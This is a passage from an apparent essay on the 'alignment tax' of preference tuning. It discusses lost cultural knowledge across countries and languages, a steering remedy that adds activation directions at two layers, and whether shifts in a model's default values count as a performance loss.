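Guessing scores 25%, so preference tuning removed about half of the model's score above chance for Algeria (7.2 of 13.9 points) and about 2% for China. This suggests that the loss can be larger for less dominant cultures. The evidence is limited because the experiment used one model, did not test English, and included no language with as little text as Yoruba. The amount of text doesn't fully explain the losses, since preference tuning did more harm in Spanish than in Indonesian.

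Algeria's score is also hard to interpret, because a question in Arabic could come from any of more than a dozen countries but only the Algerian answer is marked correct. A model that switched from Algerian to Egyptian answers would score lower even though its answers had become no more American.

### Recovering the local answers

The remedy, which Han and colleagues call surgical steering, adds two directions to the model's internal activity. It pushes towards English at layer 20 of 48, where shared knowledge improved most, and towards local answers at layer 28. To find the local direction, they compared the model's activity on the same questions with and without a country's name. At layer 28 the two directions are close to perpendicular, so they interfere less with each other.

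On the untrained model, surgical steering raised the BLEnD score from 47.6% to 55.4% and the Global MMLU score from 58.9% to 59.4%. The local direction alone produced nearly all of the BLEnD gain. The model evidently already contained many local answers that it didn't give when the question left out the country. Veselovsky and colleagues found much the same when they named the culture in a prompt.

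After preference tuning, surgical steering raised the BLEnD score from 44.3% to 50.9%. The original model scored lower than this without steering but 4.5 points higher with it, so training seems to have removed some local knowledge or made it harder to reach. Algeria's score recovered only to 36.3%, below its original 38.9%, while the scores for the other five countries all ended above their original levels.

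*Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) proposes finding the language in which a model answers a cultural question most consistently, then using those answers to train it in its weaker languages. If a model answers questions about Korean customs most consistently in Korean, it could learn from those answers instead of its English ones. Consistency is an imperfect guide to accuracy, though, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

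### Whether a displaced value is a lost ability

One objection to calling these effects a tax is that a change in values is not a loss of performance. A lower score on a chemistry exam means the model has got worse at chemistry, but there is no correct answer to how much weight a model should give to tradition. If a model gives it less weight than before, some users will be pleased and others won't.

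The reply is that a model performs worse for a user when it no longer provides what that user needs. This is clearly true of local facts. The emergency number in Greece is 112, and a model that tells someone in Athens to call 911 has made a factual error. Han and colleagues also scored the same questions before and after training, so the losses they found on BLEnD fit the usual definition of an alignment tax.

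The reply also applies to values that someone has requested. Suppose a counselling service in Nairobi instructs a model to give weight to family duty. If the model followed that instruction before an update and ignores it afterwards, it has lost an ability the service was using. A test could detect this loss by comparing how well the model follows such instructions before and after the update, using the kind of judgments Pan and colleagues collected.

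It is harder to apply to a model's default values, because no single default can suit everyone. A workable approach is to calculate a separate tax for each group:

*tax for a group = similarity to the group's opinions before − similarity after*

If that tax is larger for Jordanians than for Americans, claim A holds for opinions as well as exam scores. Ryan and colleagues found a difference of this kind, a growing American lead, but it doesn't show whether the models moved away from Jordanian opinion.

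The definition in *Value Alignment Tax* doesn't fit this reply well. It counts every unintended joint shift as a tax "regardless of its perceived valence", on the grounds that the developer has lost precision. A developer may want to know about that loss, but a shift that every user welcomes doesn't make any of them worse off.

If every displaced value counted toward the tax, safety training would also impose one by definition, since a less toxic model is worse for someone who wants insults. Few people would want to call that loss a tax. Deciding which losses to leave out requires judging which preferences a model should serve, and the raters in Ali and colleagues' study disagreed even about what was toxic.
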